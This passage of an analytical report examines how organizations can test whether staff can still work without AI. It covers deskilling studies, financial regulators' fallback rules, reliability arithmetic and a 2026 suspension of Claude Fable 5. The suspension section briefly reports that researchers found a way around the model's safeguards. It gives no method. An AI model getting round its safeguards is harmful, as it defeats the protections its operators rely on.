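When people do worse without AI, they may have lost a skill, never learned it, stopped trying as hard, or kept habits that work only with AI. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a single test score is not enough to tell them apart.

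| Cause of the drop | Evidence that would reveal it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The same people's scores before AI, and the change over the same period among similar people without it | Practice or retraining |
| Skill never learned | Scores of similar people who learned the task without AI | Teaching from the beginning |
| Lower effort | Whether a reward for good work, offered to a random half of the people tested, closes the gap | Stronger incentives or clearer responsibility |
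| Disrupted habits | Whether scores recover over a few days with no teaching | A short period of adjustment |

To show that people have lost a skill, an organization needs a baseline from before they had AI and a comparison group, because scores can change for other reasons. If detection at similar Polish clinics without AI had fallen by four points (an invented figure) over the same winter, only two points of the six-point drop could be due to AI. Budzyń and colleagues had a baseline but no comparison clinics.

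A baseline is no use when people never learned the task. Heydari points out that taking AI away shows what people can do now, but not what they could do if they had never used it, because they would have practiced differently. The comparison group therefore has to learn without AI, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's trial. A company where every recruit uses AI from the first day would have to create such a group by having some recruits learn without it. Hospitals face a similar difficulty with nurses who have never charted on paper.

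People can put in less effort without losing ability. Heydari notes that as AI becomes more reliable, checking its work catches fewer errors, so people have less reason to check carefully even if they still could. He recommends varying the incentives at random and testing ability when people are motivated to do well. None of the experiments here did this. Participants earned about $3 in Liu's study and $150 in Shen and Tamkin's, regardless of how well they did.

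Low motivation matters less if an organization wants to know whether its staff could handle an emergency, when they would presumably try hard. A test with flat pay could then make them look less capable than they are. But an outage that lasts for weeks consists mostly of ordinary work, so a team that can do the job but no longer wants to is a problem.

Disrupted habits are harder to separate from the other causes. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when they had AI. They worry that doctors look for the AI's marks instead of polyps. A doctor with this habit might keep waiting for marks even when the AI is off.

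Habits like this should change back within days, so an organization could test people repeatedly to see whether they recover. But each test also gives them practice, so an improvement could mean that they are relearning a lost skill. Heydari suggests randomly choosing some people to be tested more often than others, to measure how much the tests themselves help. An organization that mainly wants to know how long it would take to get work back to normal may need only the speed of recovery.

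"Deskilling" may be the wrong word for the drop in Poland. In the later period, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and the total number had nearly doubled. They were therefore getting almost as much unaided practice as before, so doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to have lost the skill through lack of use. If AI caused the drop, lower effort or disrupted habits are more likely explanations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without AI. More practice might not fix that. A clinic could test whether effort is the problem by telling a random half of its doctors that a colleague will review the recordings of their examinations.

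All these tests measure how well people do the work themselves. Organizations that keep staff to supervise AI also need to know whether those staff notice its mistakes. Heydari suggests testing this by planting errors, since someone could be good at doing the work and bad at catching mistakes, or the reverse.

### Developers who would not give up AI

The doctors in Poland could not choose which patients to examine with AI. The software developers in an experiment by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, had much more choice, and many avoided working without AI.

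To measure how much AI speeds up programming, METR ran a study in early 2025 and found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. It began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long they took on more than 800 tasks.

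The results suggest AI had started to save time. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the developers from the first study and 4% less for the new ones, although both differences could be due to chance. But METR concluded the data were unreliable, mainly because so many developers were reluctant to work without AI.

Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

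Because of the missing tasks, METR's experiment probably underestimated how much time AI saves. In a test of dependence, they would make people look better able to work without AI than they are. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours with AI. Without it, six would take three hours each and four would take 20 hours each, the figure that a developer in METR's experiment gave for the kind of task they avoided submitting. If the developer submits only the six easier tasks, the test will show that work takes 50% longer without AI. But all ten would take 98 hours without AI instead of 20, nearly five times as long.

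The example is deliberately extreme. METR thought the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But those developers were probably the heaviest AI users, and an organization testing for dependence would be most concerned about them. The bias should also grow as AI improves, because people will have more tasks they would hate to do by hand.

Some developers may have refused because of lower pay, which METR had cut from $150 an hour in the first study to $50 in the second. Based on its surveys and interviews, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but it acknowledges that the pay cut probably contributed. It could have separated the two effects by offering different rates to different developers at random.

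Refusing to do a task is also different from being unable to do it. A developer who avoids 20 hours of tedious work might do it well if an employer insisted. But an organization that wants to take work back from AI needs people who are willing to do it, and if many refuse, the change could be slow or expensive.

People can also quietly ignore an instruction to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, and then confirmed that people were following the rules. Without recordings or some other check, an employer could easily mistake work done with AI for proof that its staff can manage without it.

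METR is considering several changes to its design. More people might cooperate if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the hard ones, although the tasks might not resemble their real work. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but then more people might refuse to join.

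None of these changes would eliminate refusals, so it matters how researchers count them. Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as unsolved, so people who gave up lowered their group's score. In METR's study, tasks that developers never submitted did not appear in the results. An employer could ask for the full list of planned work before announcing which tasks people must do without AI. It could then report any tasks that people withdraw or leave unfinished alongside the results. Google similarly records a service exempted from its disaster tests as having failed.

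## Bank supervisors and the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

METR could not make developers give up AI for an experiment, but financial supervisors can order a bank to test its fallbacks, read the results and penalize the bank if it does poorly. If anyone already requires staff to show that they can work without AI, it is probably a bank supervisor.

### Australia's letter on AI

In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds, looked at how some of the largest were using AI. All of them were adopting it, and many were trying it out or introducing it for programming, sorting insurance claims, processing loan applications, preventing fraud and dealing with customers.

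The following April, APRA (2026) wrote to the whole industry that where AI supports critical operations, "credible fallback processes are required". Few of the companies had shown robust contingency planning or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider, although some depended heavily on a single provider for several uses. APRA gave no counts and looked only at large companies. Smaller ones probably have fewer people to spare for such tests.

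The letter does not define "credible", so a second AI model, a team of claims assessors or a decision to stop taking loan applications could all qualify. Its more detailed expectations are about whether a company could realistically replace a critical AI provider or move its work elsewhere. APRA also wants companies to train staff in AI's uses, misuses and limitations, but the letter does not mention training them to do the work without AI. APRA expects people to be involved in high-risk decisions, and they can hardly judge an AI's recommendation on a loan if they have forgotten how to assess a loan application themselves.

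APRA did not report whether any of the companies had tested doing the work by hand. But switching suppliers is easier than going back to manual work, so a company that has not tested a switch has probably not tested manual work either.

In June and July 2026, APRA and ASIC, Australia's markets regulator, held nine meetings with more than 380 financial companies and suppliers. Their summary, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), lists "tested fallback arrangements" among the evidence that a company is prepared for the loss of a provider. It also advises managers to treat any key decision they would be debating for the first time during an incident as a priority gap. This is good advice about authority, which was also a problem for Google's planners when everyone who could approve anything was in Mountain View. But the meetings were mostly about cyberattacks that use AI, and the summary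 does not discuss whether staff are losing skills.

### What existing rules make companies test

Australia already had a binding standard on keeping critical operations going, CPS 230, which took effect in July 2025. Smaller companies had another 12 months to meet its continuity requirements. APRA's *CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2024), which APRA has since replaced, quotes the standard at length.

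For each critical operation, a company must set three limits: how long an interruption may last, how much data it could accept losing, and the minimum service it will provide while using alternative arrangements. A company claiming reversibility would need to state limits almost identical to the first and third.

The company must then hold an exercise every year and test whether it can stay within its limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios, including the loss of an important supplier. The guide suggested covering all critical operations over a cycle of, for example, three years. It also said test reports would typically state whether the company met its limits and which operations it left out of testing.

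CPS 230 also requires companies to maintain the people, resources and technology that their plans depend on, but it lets them choose the fallback. If an insurer's main AI model fails in an exercise and a second model processes the claims at full speed, the insurer passes without any of its assessors assessing a claim.

The standard is also limited in scope. Its minimum list of critical operations includes payments, insurance claims, customer enquiries and the computer systems that critical operations need, but not lending or writing software. If a bank's programmers could no longer repair its code without AI, the bank would still be within all its limits until something broke that the AI could not fix.

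The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. Banks and other financial companies must test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include a switch from their main systems to the backups. They must also test their plans for leaving the suppliers of critical services, a kind of test that APRA found few Australian companies had done.

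The European Commission's detailed rules, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 25*, require the tests to assess whether a company can keep its critical functions going in severe but plausible scenarios. The company must also verify that its staff, systems and suppliers can respond adequately. These rules come closer than CPS 230 to testing people, but they don't require a loan officer to assess an application by hand. Staff could respond adequately by starting the backup and calling the supplier.

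Certain smaller companies follow simpler rules. According to Advisera's *Article 40*, they must test their data backup and restoration procedures every year, and tests of their continuity plans must "demonstrate" that they could keep going. This requirement concerns the survival of the business, so the tests need not involve any particular skill.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI-specific guidelines on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover oversight, risk management throughout an AI system's life, and AI from outside suppliers, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions remain accountable for AI that a supplier develops or runs.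 The expectations on oversight start in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the draft of these guidelines and a handbook that MAS published with the industry in March 2026. Under the draft, a company rates each use of AI partly by how much the company relies on it. People who monitor AI need the ability and authority to do so, and those who develop or deploy it need to be competent. These expectations are useful, and the rating could help a company decide where it needs a fallback. But people can be competent at running an AI system without being able to do its work themselves, and the law firm's summary includes no expectation that anyone demonstrate that work without AI. *MAS rolls out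 AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance on AI agents, so it could still add such a requirement.

| Rules | What a company has to show | Must people show they can do the work without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| APRA's letter, 2026 | A "credible" fallback where AI supports critical operations | No, a second model could qualify |
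| Australia's CPS 230 | In a yearly exercise, that it can stay within its own limits on time and service | No, unless its own plan relies on manual work |
| EU's DORA | In a yearly test, that its critical functions continue and its staff respond adequately | Only in part, since staff may respond by operating a backup |
| Singapore's guidelines, 2026 | Oversight, risk assessment, controls and competent staff | Not among the main expectations |

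Supervisors have a good reason to leave the choice to companies. A customer whose salary arrives on time doesn't care whether a person or a spare computer sent it. There is also some work that people cannot take over. A bank's software checks card payments for fraud just before approving them, and staff could not do that fast enough by hand, just as the hospital laboratory could not manually process its usual thousands of tests an hour. For such work, a simpler automatic rule or a lower spending limit would be a better fallback.

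The drawback is that each company will tend to choose the fallback that is easiest to test. With AI, that is usually another model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Two months after APRA's letter, a government order took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market overnight. Anthropic had released both AI models on June 9, 2026. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners for defending against cyberattacks.

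At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

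Customers had very little time to prepare. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when his own access ended by running a short program that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after Anthropic received the directive. The next attempt returned an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

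On June 26, some US organizations received approval to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access on July 1, after 19 days.

### Why it was mainly a test of substitution

The suspension was a poor test of manual capability for two reasons. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so nobody could have lost a skill by relying on it. Many users had probably lost or never learned some skills while using earlier models, but Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors still worked. A programmer who had used Fable 5 on Friday afternoon could continue with Opus 4.8 that night.

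Research firms that advise large companies expected little damage. In *Total Recall*, Forrester judged that most large companies had not yet built Fable 5 into their products and services in any meaningful way. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, Gartner also thought the short time since release had limited the immediate impact. Both analyses appeared while the models were still off and rest on the analysts' judgment, not on a count of companies that switched models or stopped work.

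Later buying decisions also suggest that many companies could manage with a substitute. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reported that Fable 5's adoption leveled off after its return because businesses found that cheaper models could do most of what they needed. This evidence is indirect because it concerns purchases after the suspension and doesn't measure how well companies coped in June.

For some work, though, the substitutes were clearly weaker. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that Fable 5's lead over other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. Gartner advised companies to separate processes that could use another model from those that depended on Fable 5's highest abilities. It warned that the second group might "fail back" to humans. It also told managers to find out which teams had built their habits around the new models and what skills those teams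 could fall back on.

Gartner's warning raises a problem, because the tasks most likely to return to people would be the ones that weaker models could not do, and these are presumably hard for people too. After three days of using the model, a company probably still had somebody who had done such work recently, but after three years it might have neither a person nor a weaker model that could do it.

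### When the spare disappears too

Companies that switched to another supplier in June were relying on that supplier to remain available, which was not certain. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Customers could still use OpenAI's older models, but two leading suppliers faced restrictions on their newest models at about the same time.

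Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in saying so, but its claim that competing models could find the same flaws points to a weakness in relying on a substitute model. If the government is concerned about something many models can do, it has a reason to restrict many of them. A single order could therefore remove two models from different companies, even if they run on separate computers.

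Forrester recommended that companies explore local models, which run on their own machines, and suppliers in other regions as backups. It also warned that simply moving to a European or Chinese supplier would swap one government's control for another's. A local model is probably the best protection against a sudden order, because nobody outside the company has to keep it running. But it may be weaker, and it doesn't preserve the staff's skills.

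The model that returned on July 1 also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the filter blocked a request, the user received a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding tasks and basic biology questions. A company that had built a process around the original Fable 5 would have needed to retest that process once access returned.

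### One user's rehearsal

Switching models is easy for someone typing questions into a chat window, but harder for a company whose software sends instructions to a model and acts on the replies. The most detailed account of such a switch is a single anecdote by a developer, Kondratiuk, in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*.

On Saturday, June 13, Kondratiuk ran his most important AI workflow, which turns a software specification into a list of engineering tasks, from start to finish on another vendor's model. He had assumed for months that he could switch but had never tried. The suspension prompted the test, but it was a voluntary rehearsal. He did not say that the workflow had been using Fable 5, and he wrote as though its usual model was still available.

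Kondratiuk's prompt, the written instruction he gave the model, failed first. It was short because he had adjusted it over time to suit one model that filled in the missing structure by itself. The backup model's answer was vague and disorganized, so he spent about 20 minutes spelling out the format he wanted, the maximum size of a task and how to record which tasks depended on others.

The other failure was more dangerous. At one step, the model was supposed to call a tool, a separate program that fetches current data. The backup model required a different format for such calls, so the call did nothing and produced no error. The model then wrote a plausible list of tasks using old data. Kondratiuk noticed only because he was looking for problems.

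An ordinary failover test could easily have missed this, because the backup model was running, accepted the request and returned a list in the right form. To catch the problem, someone had to know what the list should contain. Even when substitution works as planned, it can therefore depend on people with the skill to judge whether the substitute is doing the job properly. A company could check by having an experienced employee do a few of the tasks by hand and comparing the results with the new model's, but only if someone there can still do the work by hand.

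The anecdote can't show how common such failures are. Kondratiuk ran one workflow on one backup and published no logs. In a comment on his article, he said he had first tried a less important workflow and found two silent failures within ten minutes, which fits poorly with his main account of a single run. But both problems he described are easy to reproduce, and a company could find out in an afternoon whether it has them.

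### A suspension that would have tested people

The June suspension would have tested manual capability only if it had covered every model that could do the work and affected people who had relied on those models for months or years. Supervisors could create those conditions on a small scale. CPS 230 lets APRA add its own scenario to a company's exercise, so APRA could tell an insurer to assume that all outside AI models are unavailable and that its staff must assess claims themselves. APRA would also have to decide how long to keep the models off, and some proposals call for 72 hours.

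Such an exercise would show whether the company's limits are realistic. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and ten assessors handle them all with AI (these figures are invented). If each assessor can process 25 claims a day by hand, the team can process 250, a quarter of the usual number. An insurer that had promised to maintain half its normal service would need ten more trained assessors. In a 19-day outage, the original ten would build up a backlog of 14,250 claims. The insurer cannot do this calculation until it has measured how many claims its assessors can process correctly by hand, and testing a switch to a second model would not measure that.

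### The New York Stock Exchange's backup

A fallback can also cause the trouble it is meant to prevent. On January 24, 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold the opening auctions that normally set the day's first price for many stocks. Trading began anyway, and the prices of more than 250 stocks swung wildly. The exchange had to halt trading in some stocks and cancel thousands of trades.

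The exchange blamed a manual error in the setup of its disaster recovery system at the start of the day. News reports traced the error to an employee who had made a mistake in the shutdown routine and left a backup system running. When the main system started, it behaved as though trading had already begun and skipped the auctions.

This shows that an organization has to practice ending a fallback as well as starting one. The Australian hospital had a similar problem when some patients had paper and electronic records at once. The exchange's problem was not a failure of manual trading, and it does not mean that the exchange would have been safer without a backup.

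A company that switches between AI models could make the same kind of mistake. When Fable 5 was suspended, a program written to keep retrying it would have received only errors, as Willison's did. If the company moved the work to another model and forgot about the old program, that program could have started working again on July 1, alongside its replacement. This would be a nuisance if the work were a list of engineering tasks, but if it were insurance claims, the company might pay some customers twice.

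## Do tests reveal the loss in time? The cases compared, with the arithmetic

A test can measure skill accurately and still come too late to help. The US Navy took three months to check how well its junior officers handled ships, but did so about 15 years after cutting their training. The table compares ten of the tests described so far. It leaves out bank supervisors because their rules let each company make most choices about testing.

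| Test | Surprise | Length | Realism | Who took part | What it measured | Did anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's disaster tests | Dates known, failures hidden | Several days a year | Live systems | Hundreds of staff, with key people barred | Whether services and procedures held up | Yes, staff track each problem |
| Netflix's experiments | Most staff notice nothing | Working hours only | Live systems | 1% of users | Videos started | Yes, in the software |
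| 747 pilots without automation | Faults hidden | About 5 hours | Simulator | 16 volunteers | Control, navigation and diagnosis | Research only |
| Airline proficiency checks | Date and much of the content known | One simulator session | Simulator | Every pilot | Set maneuvers | Yes, a pilot who fails can lose the right to fly |
| Sydney's planned downtime | Two months' notice | 8 hours | Real patients, quiet night | Staff on duty | Major incidents and staff opinions | Yes, with new training and support |
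| US grid restoration study | None | Interviews and visits | Discussion only | 8 organizations chosen for competence | Plans and past drills | Advice was nonbinding |
| Navy ship-handling check | Visits announced, names and content hidden | 35 minutes | Simulator | 164 officers picked at random | Rules and judgment | Yes, over several years |
| Malmstrom's missile tests | Answers leaked | Three tests a month | Written | Every missile officer | Recall | Only after the scandal |
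| Polish endoscopists | AI visibly off | Three months | Real patients | 19 doctors | Examinations that found a growth | Researchers called for trials |
| METR's developers | Told for each task | Months | Real work | 57 people who agreed | Time taken | METR is changing the design |

Tests that looked closely at skill were mostly short and done in simulators. The Sydney hospitals had a much more realistic test but didn't count medication errors. The Polish study was both realistic and precise because clinics already record what doctors find in each examination. Other organizations could use the same method where their ordinary records show how good the work is.

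The choice of participants also biases the results. Testing volunteers or organizations with a good reputation probably makes a fallback look better than it is, while barring experts, as Google does, makes it look worse. Of the ten cases, only the Navy's check used a random sample of staff.

None of the ten cases shows an organization catching a slow decline in skill while it was still small. Organizations may not publish such successes. But most of these tests were also too rare, narrow or small to be likely to catch such a decline, as simple arithmetic shows.

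### How long a hidden failure lasts

Safety engineers have a formula for standby equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it fails λ times a year on average, and engineers test it every T years and repair it at once. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point between them, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The equipment is therefore unavailable for about this fraction of the time:

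λT / 2

Suppose a team loses the ability to work by hand about once every five years, perhaps because a key person leaves, so λ is 0.2 a year (an invented figure). With a yearly test, the team can't work by hand 10% of the time (0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.10), which is also the chance that an emergency at a random moment comes when nobody can do the work. A test every two years would double that to 20%.

The formula is an approximation that works only for very small failure rates (GlobalSpec, *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*). The exact answer here is 9.4%, so the error is small.

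### What a partial test leaves hidden

The formula also assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a perfect test matches the conditions of a real emergency, reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and is followed by repairs that leave the equipment as good as new.

Engineers often can't achieve this even with a valve. According to Valve Magazine (2017), a test that only confirms that a valve opens and closes fully is typically about 70% effective, and it may be much less effective if the valve also has to seal tightly. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. *Testing and Maintenance*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of starting a fire on an offshore platform to test its fire detectors.

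Suppose, then, that the yearly test reveals only 60% of failures, and that a full test every five years reveals the rest. Failures of the first kind stay hidden for half a year on average, and the others for two and a half years:

0.2 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5) = 0.26

The fallback is now missing about 26% of the time by the approximation, but the failure rate is high enough for the approximation to be noticeably off, and the exact figure is about 22%. Failures that the yearly test cannot reveal account for roughly three-quarters of the missing time, although they are only 40% of all failures.

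Rausand and Lundteigen also describe a way to estimate a test's coverage. Engineers list the ways a valve can fail and estimate how common each one is and how likely the test is to reveal it. They multiply the two estimates for each kind of failure, then add up the results. The same method works for a manual fallback. The figures below, for a short live drill, are invented.

| How the fallback fails | Share of failures | Chance the drill reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
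|---|---|---|---|
| People have lost the skill | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Too few people for the full workload | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Tools or documents are missing or out of date | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Nobody can authorize or coordinate the switch | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

A tabletop exercise might reveal 90% of the problems with authority, 50% of those with tools and documents, and 40% of those with staffing, but only 5% of the lost skill. Its overall coverage would be 38%. These percentages are guesses, as a real organization's would be, but writing them down makes planners admit what their drill cannot find. In this example, a short drill finds hardly any staffing problems, and holding it more often would not change that.

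### Adding the time to repair

Retraining people takes much longer than replacing a part. Rausand and Lundteigen include repair by adding the average repair time to the time each failure stays hidden. If a team needs six months to recover its ability, this adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the fallback is missing for 36% of the time. The organization could reduce that in several ways:

| Change | Share of time without a fallback |
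|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Hold the partial test every six months, not every year | 33% |
| Retrain people in three months, not six | 31% |
| Improve the partial test so that it reveals 90% of failures | 24% |
| Hold the full test every two years, not every five | 24% |

The formula makes all of these figures somewhat too high, but not enough to change their order. Holding the same easy drill twice as often helps least, though it is probably the simplest change to make.

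Partial tests are still useful. Plant operators often move a shutdown valve only 15% or 20% of the way to check whether it is stuck without stopping production. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that some operators add these tests to their usual full tests to improve safety, while others use them so they can hold full tests less often and save money. The second approach is risky for a manual fallback, because an organization that overestimates what its short drills reveal will put off the full test, which is the only one that could correct the mistake.

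Google sensibly combines the two kinds of test. *Weathering the Unexpected* recommends testing routine failures continuously and saving the big annual exercise for failures that involve several systems and teams.

### Where people differ from valves

The formula treats a fallback as either working or failed. But skill usually fades gradually, so an organization has to decide how slow or inaccurate the work can become before it counts as a failure. A team might still manage a quiet day long after it has become too slow for a busy one.

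Unlike an ordinary valve test, which at best leaves the valve as it was, a drill also gives people practice, so frequent drills are more valuable than the formula suggests. But if skills faded at the average rate in Tatel's analysis, a newly trained team would lose more than half of its gains in accuracy before the next yearly drill.

Parts of a fallback also fail at different rates, so one test interval won't suit them all. Casner and colleagues note, for example, that pilots have to practice cognitive skills more often than control skills. A written procedure may go out of date whenever the software changes, which could be every few weeks.

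Finally, colleagues tend to lose the same skill for the same reason. Suppose a company has two people who can do a job by hand, each with the failure rate used above and a perfect yearly test. If their losses were independent, both would be unable to do it about 1.3% of the time. If half of all losses affected both of them, because both had handed the task to the same tool, that would rise to about 5%. Cross-training a second person therefore protects a company well against resignations, but much less well against skill loss from a tool that everyone uses.

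### How many people to test

An organization that tests a few people can get an unlucky or a lucky sample. Suppose that 90% of staff could once pass a test of manual work and that only 70% can now. The organization tests ten people picked at random and investigates if seven or fewer pass. It will notice the decline about 62% of the time. If nothing has changed, it will still investigate needlessly about 7% of the time. Testing 30 people gives better results:

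| True pass rate | Chance of an alarm: 10 people, 7 or fewer pass | Chance of an alarm: 30 people, 23 or fewer pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, no decline | 7% | 3% |
| 80% | 32% | 39% |
| 70% | 62% | 84% |

Neither test is good at detecting a decline to 80%, so an organization that waits for a failed test before acting will often miss the early stage, when the loss is easiest to repair.

An organization could repeat the ten-person test the next year. If the pass rate stays at 70%, the chance of at least one alarm rises to 85%, but a loss that the first test missed would go undetected for another year. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. An organization whose staff have lost no skill would have about a 30% chance of at least one in five years.

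Recording scores is a cheaper improvement than testing more people. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 70% means the average has dropped by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. An alarm based on the average score of ten people would catch this drop about 82% of the time, with the same 7% rate of false alarms. That is nearly as good as testing 30 people and recording only whether they passed.

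These calculations assume that the organization has enough people to sample and knows the original pass rate, which it can measure only before the skill fades. A team of eight can test everyone on several tasks, but it learns less than it would from the same number of tests on different people, because someone who fails one task is more likely to fail the next.

### The deadline for finding out

An organization can rebuild a skill easily while it still has people who can teach it, documents that describe it and tools to practice with. A test therefore comes in time only if the organization can detect the loss and finish rebuilding the skill before it loses any of these resources that are essential.

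A hypothetical insurer hands claims assessment to an AI system in January 2027, when 90% of its assessors can pass a manual test. The pass rate then falls by five percentage points a year. Each January from 2028, the insurer tests ten assessors picked at random and treats seven or fewer passes as an alarm. After an alarm, it needs three months to confirm the result and find the money, then nine months to retrain its staff. The last people who can teach the work retire at the end of June 2030.

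| Test | True pass rate | Chance of an alarm by then | Retraining after an alarm would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 85% | 18% | January 2029 |
| January 2029 | 80% | 44% | January 2030 |
| January 2030 | 75% | 71% | January 2031, too late |
| January 2031 | 70% | 89% | January 2032, too late |

The insurer will probably discover the decline eventually, but it has only a 44% chance of discovering it in time. Testing 30 assessors each year and treating 24 or fewer passes as an alarm would raise that chance to 70%, while keeping the rate of false alarms at about 7%. Persuading the teachers to stay one more year would raise it to 71%, because an alarm in January 2030 would then still be useful. Doing both would raise it to 94%.

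The insurer can't know in advance how fast the skill will fade, but it can find out when its experienced staff plan to leave and work backward from that date. Retraining takes a year and must be finished by June 2030, so the insurer has to hold its most thorough test before the summer of 2029. The test in January 2030 is too late, because the experienced staff would leave before they could finish retraining the others.

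Missing the deadline usually makes rebuilding the skill slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Retired employees may agree to come back, and other organizations may still teach the skill, as merchant navy academies do with the sextant. A skill would be much harder to recover if only one company ever needed it, or if a whole industry had handed it to machines at about the same time.

### Exercise Cygnus: a warning in 2016, unfinished repairs in 2020

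Finding a weakness early helps only if someone fixes it. In October 2016 the UK government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. The government's response to the exercise is unusually well documented, although the exercise didn't test whether people could work without automation.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), more than 950 people took part in the exercise. The scenario began seven weeks into a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Officials staged four meetings of the government's crisis committee. The exercise report concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons. One was that participants relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

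In March 2017 the government set up a board to make the repairs, with a deadline of early 2018. That August, a senior official warned that too few resources had gone into the work. In April 2018 two ministers told colleagues that there was more to do and promised another update in early 2019. Officials then turned to preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on January 23, 2020, as Covid-19 was emerging. A government tally from June 2020, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), listed eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as in progress.

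The warning from Cygnus therefore came more than three years before the UK needed the repairs. If the board had met its original deadline, it would have finished almost two years before they were needed. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because it suggested that everything was under control. Managers elsewhere could easily make the same mistake when a drill's findings have led to a committee and a work plan but no completed repairs.

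The time spent on leaving the European Union was not entirely lost. Ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff for that work, and that these staff could then help with the pandemic. Officials had also finished some of the work that followed Cygnus, including a draft pandemic law.

The inquiry concluded that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its past exercises and had a better system for running them. That seems likely, but acting on the lessons of Cygnus alone would have left large gaps. The exercise covered only flu, and because it began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, it could not test whether officials could stop the virus early. No UK exercise before Covid-19 had tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

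More recent figures suggest that repairs still take a long time, even at an agency that tracks them closely. UKHSA (2025), the UK's health security agency, reported that by the end of 2024 it had completed 139 of 210 actions from lessons it had identified in 2023. It had expected 61 of the 210 to take less than three months, but 23 of those were still unfinished.

A completed action doesn't prove that the weakness is gone, either. Google learned that its emergency conference call was too small only because it tested its communications plan a second time. If an organization leaves each finding open until a later test confirms the repair, its list of problems will be longer but more accurate.

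Reporting takes time too. The inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and a plan of action within six. The UK had finished the live phases of its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, by November 2025, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). A recovery phase was to follow in 2026, and the full report is due in winter 2026, according to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*.

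If the invented insurer had a delay of that kind, taking a year to report each test result before starting its year of repairs, an alarm in January 2029 would also come too late. Only the first test could then help, and the chance of a timely alarm would fall from 44% to 18%.

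## Designing a drill that shows whether work given to AI can be taken back

A company needs some form of AI-off drill to detect lost skills while it can still rebuild them. Researchers have proposed several such drills, and at least one software company has tried a mild version. Most of the proposals are untested, and each leaves out something that an insurer or a software team would need.

### Stopping an AI and taking over its work

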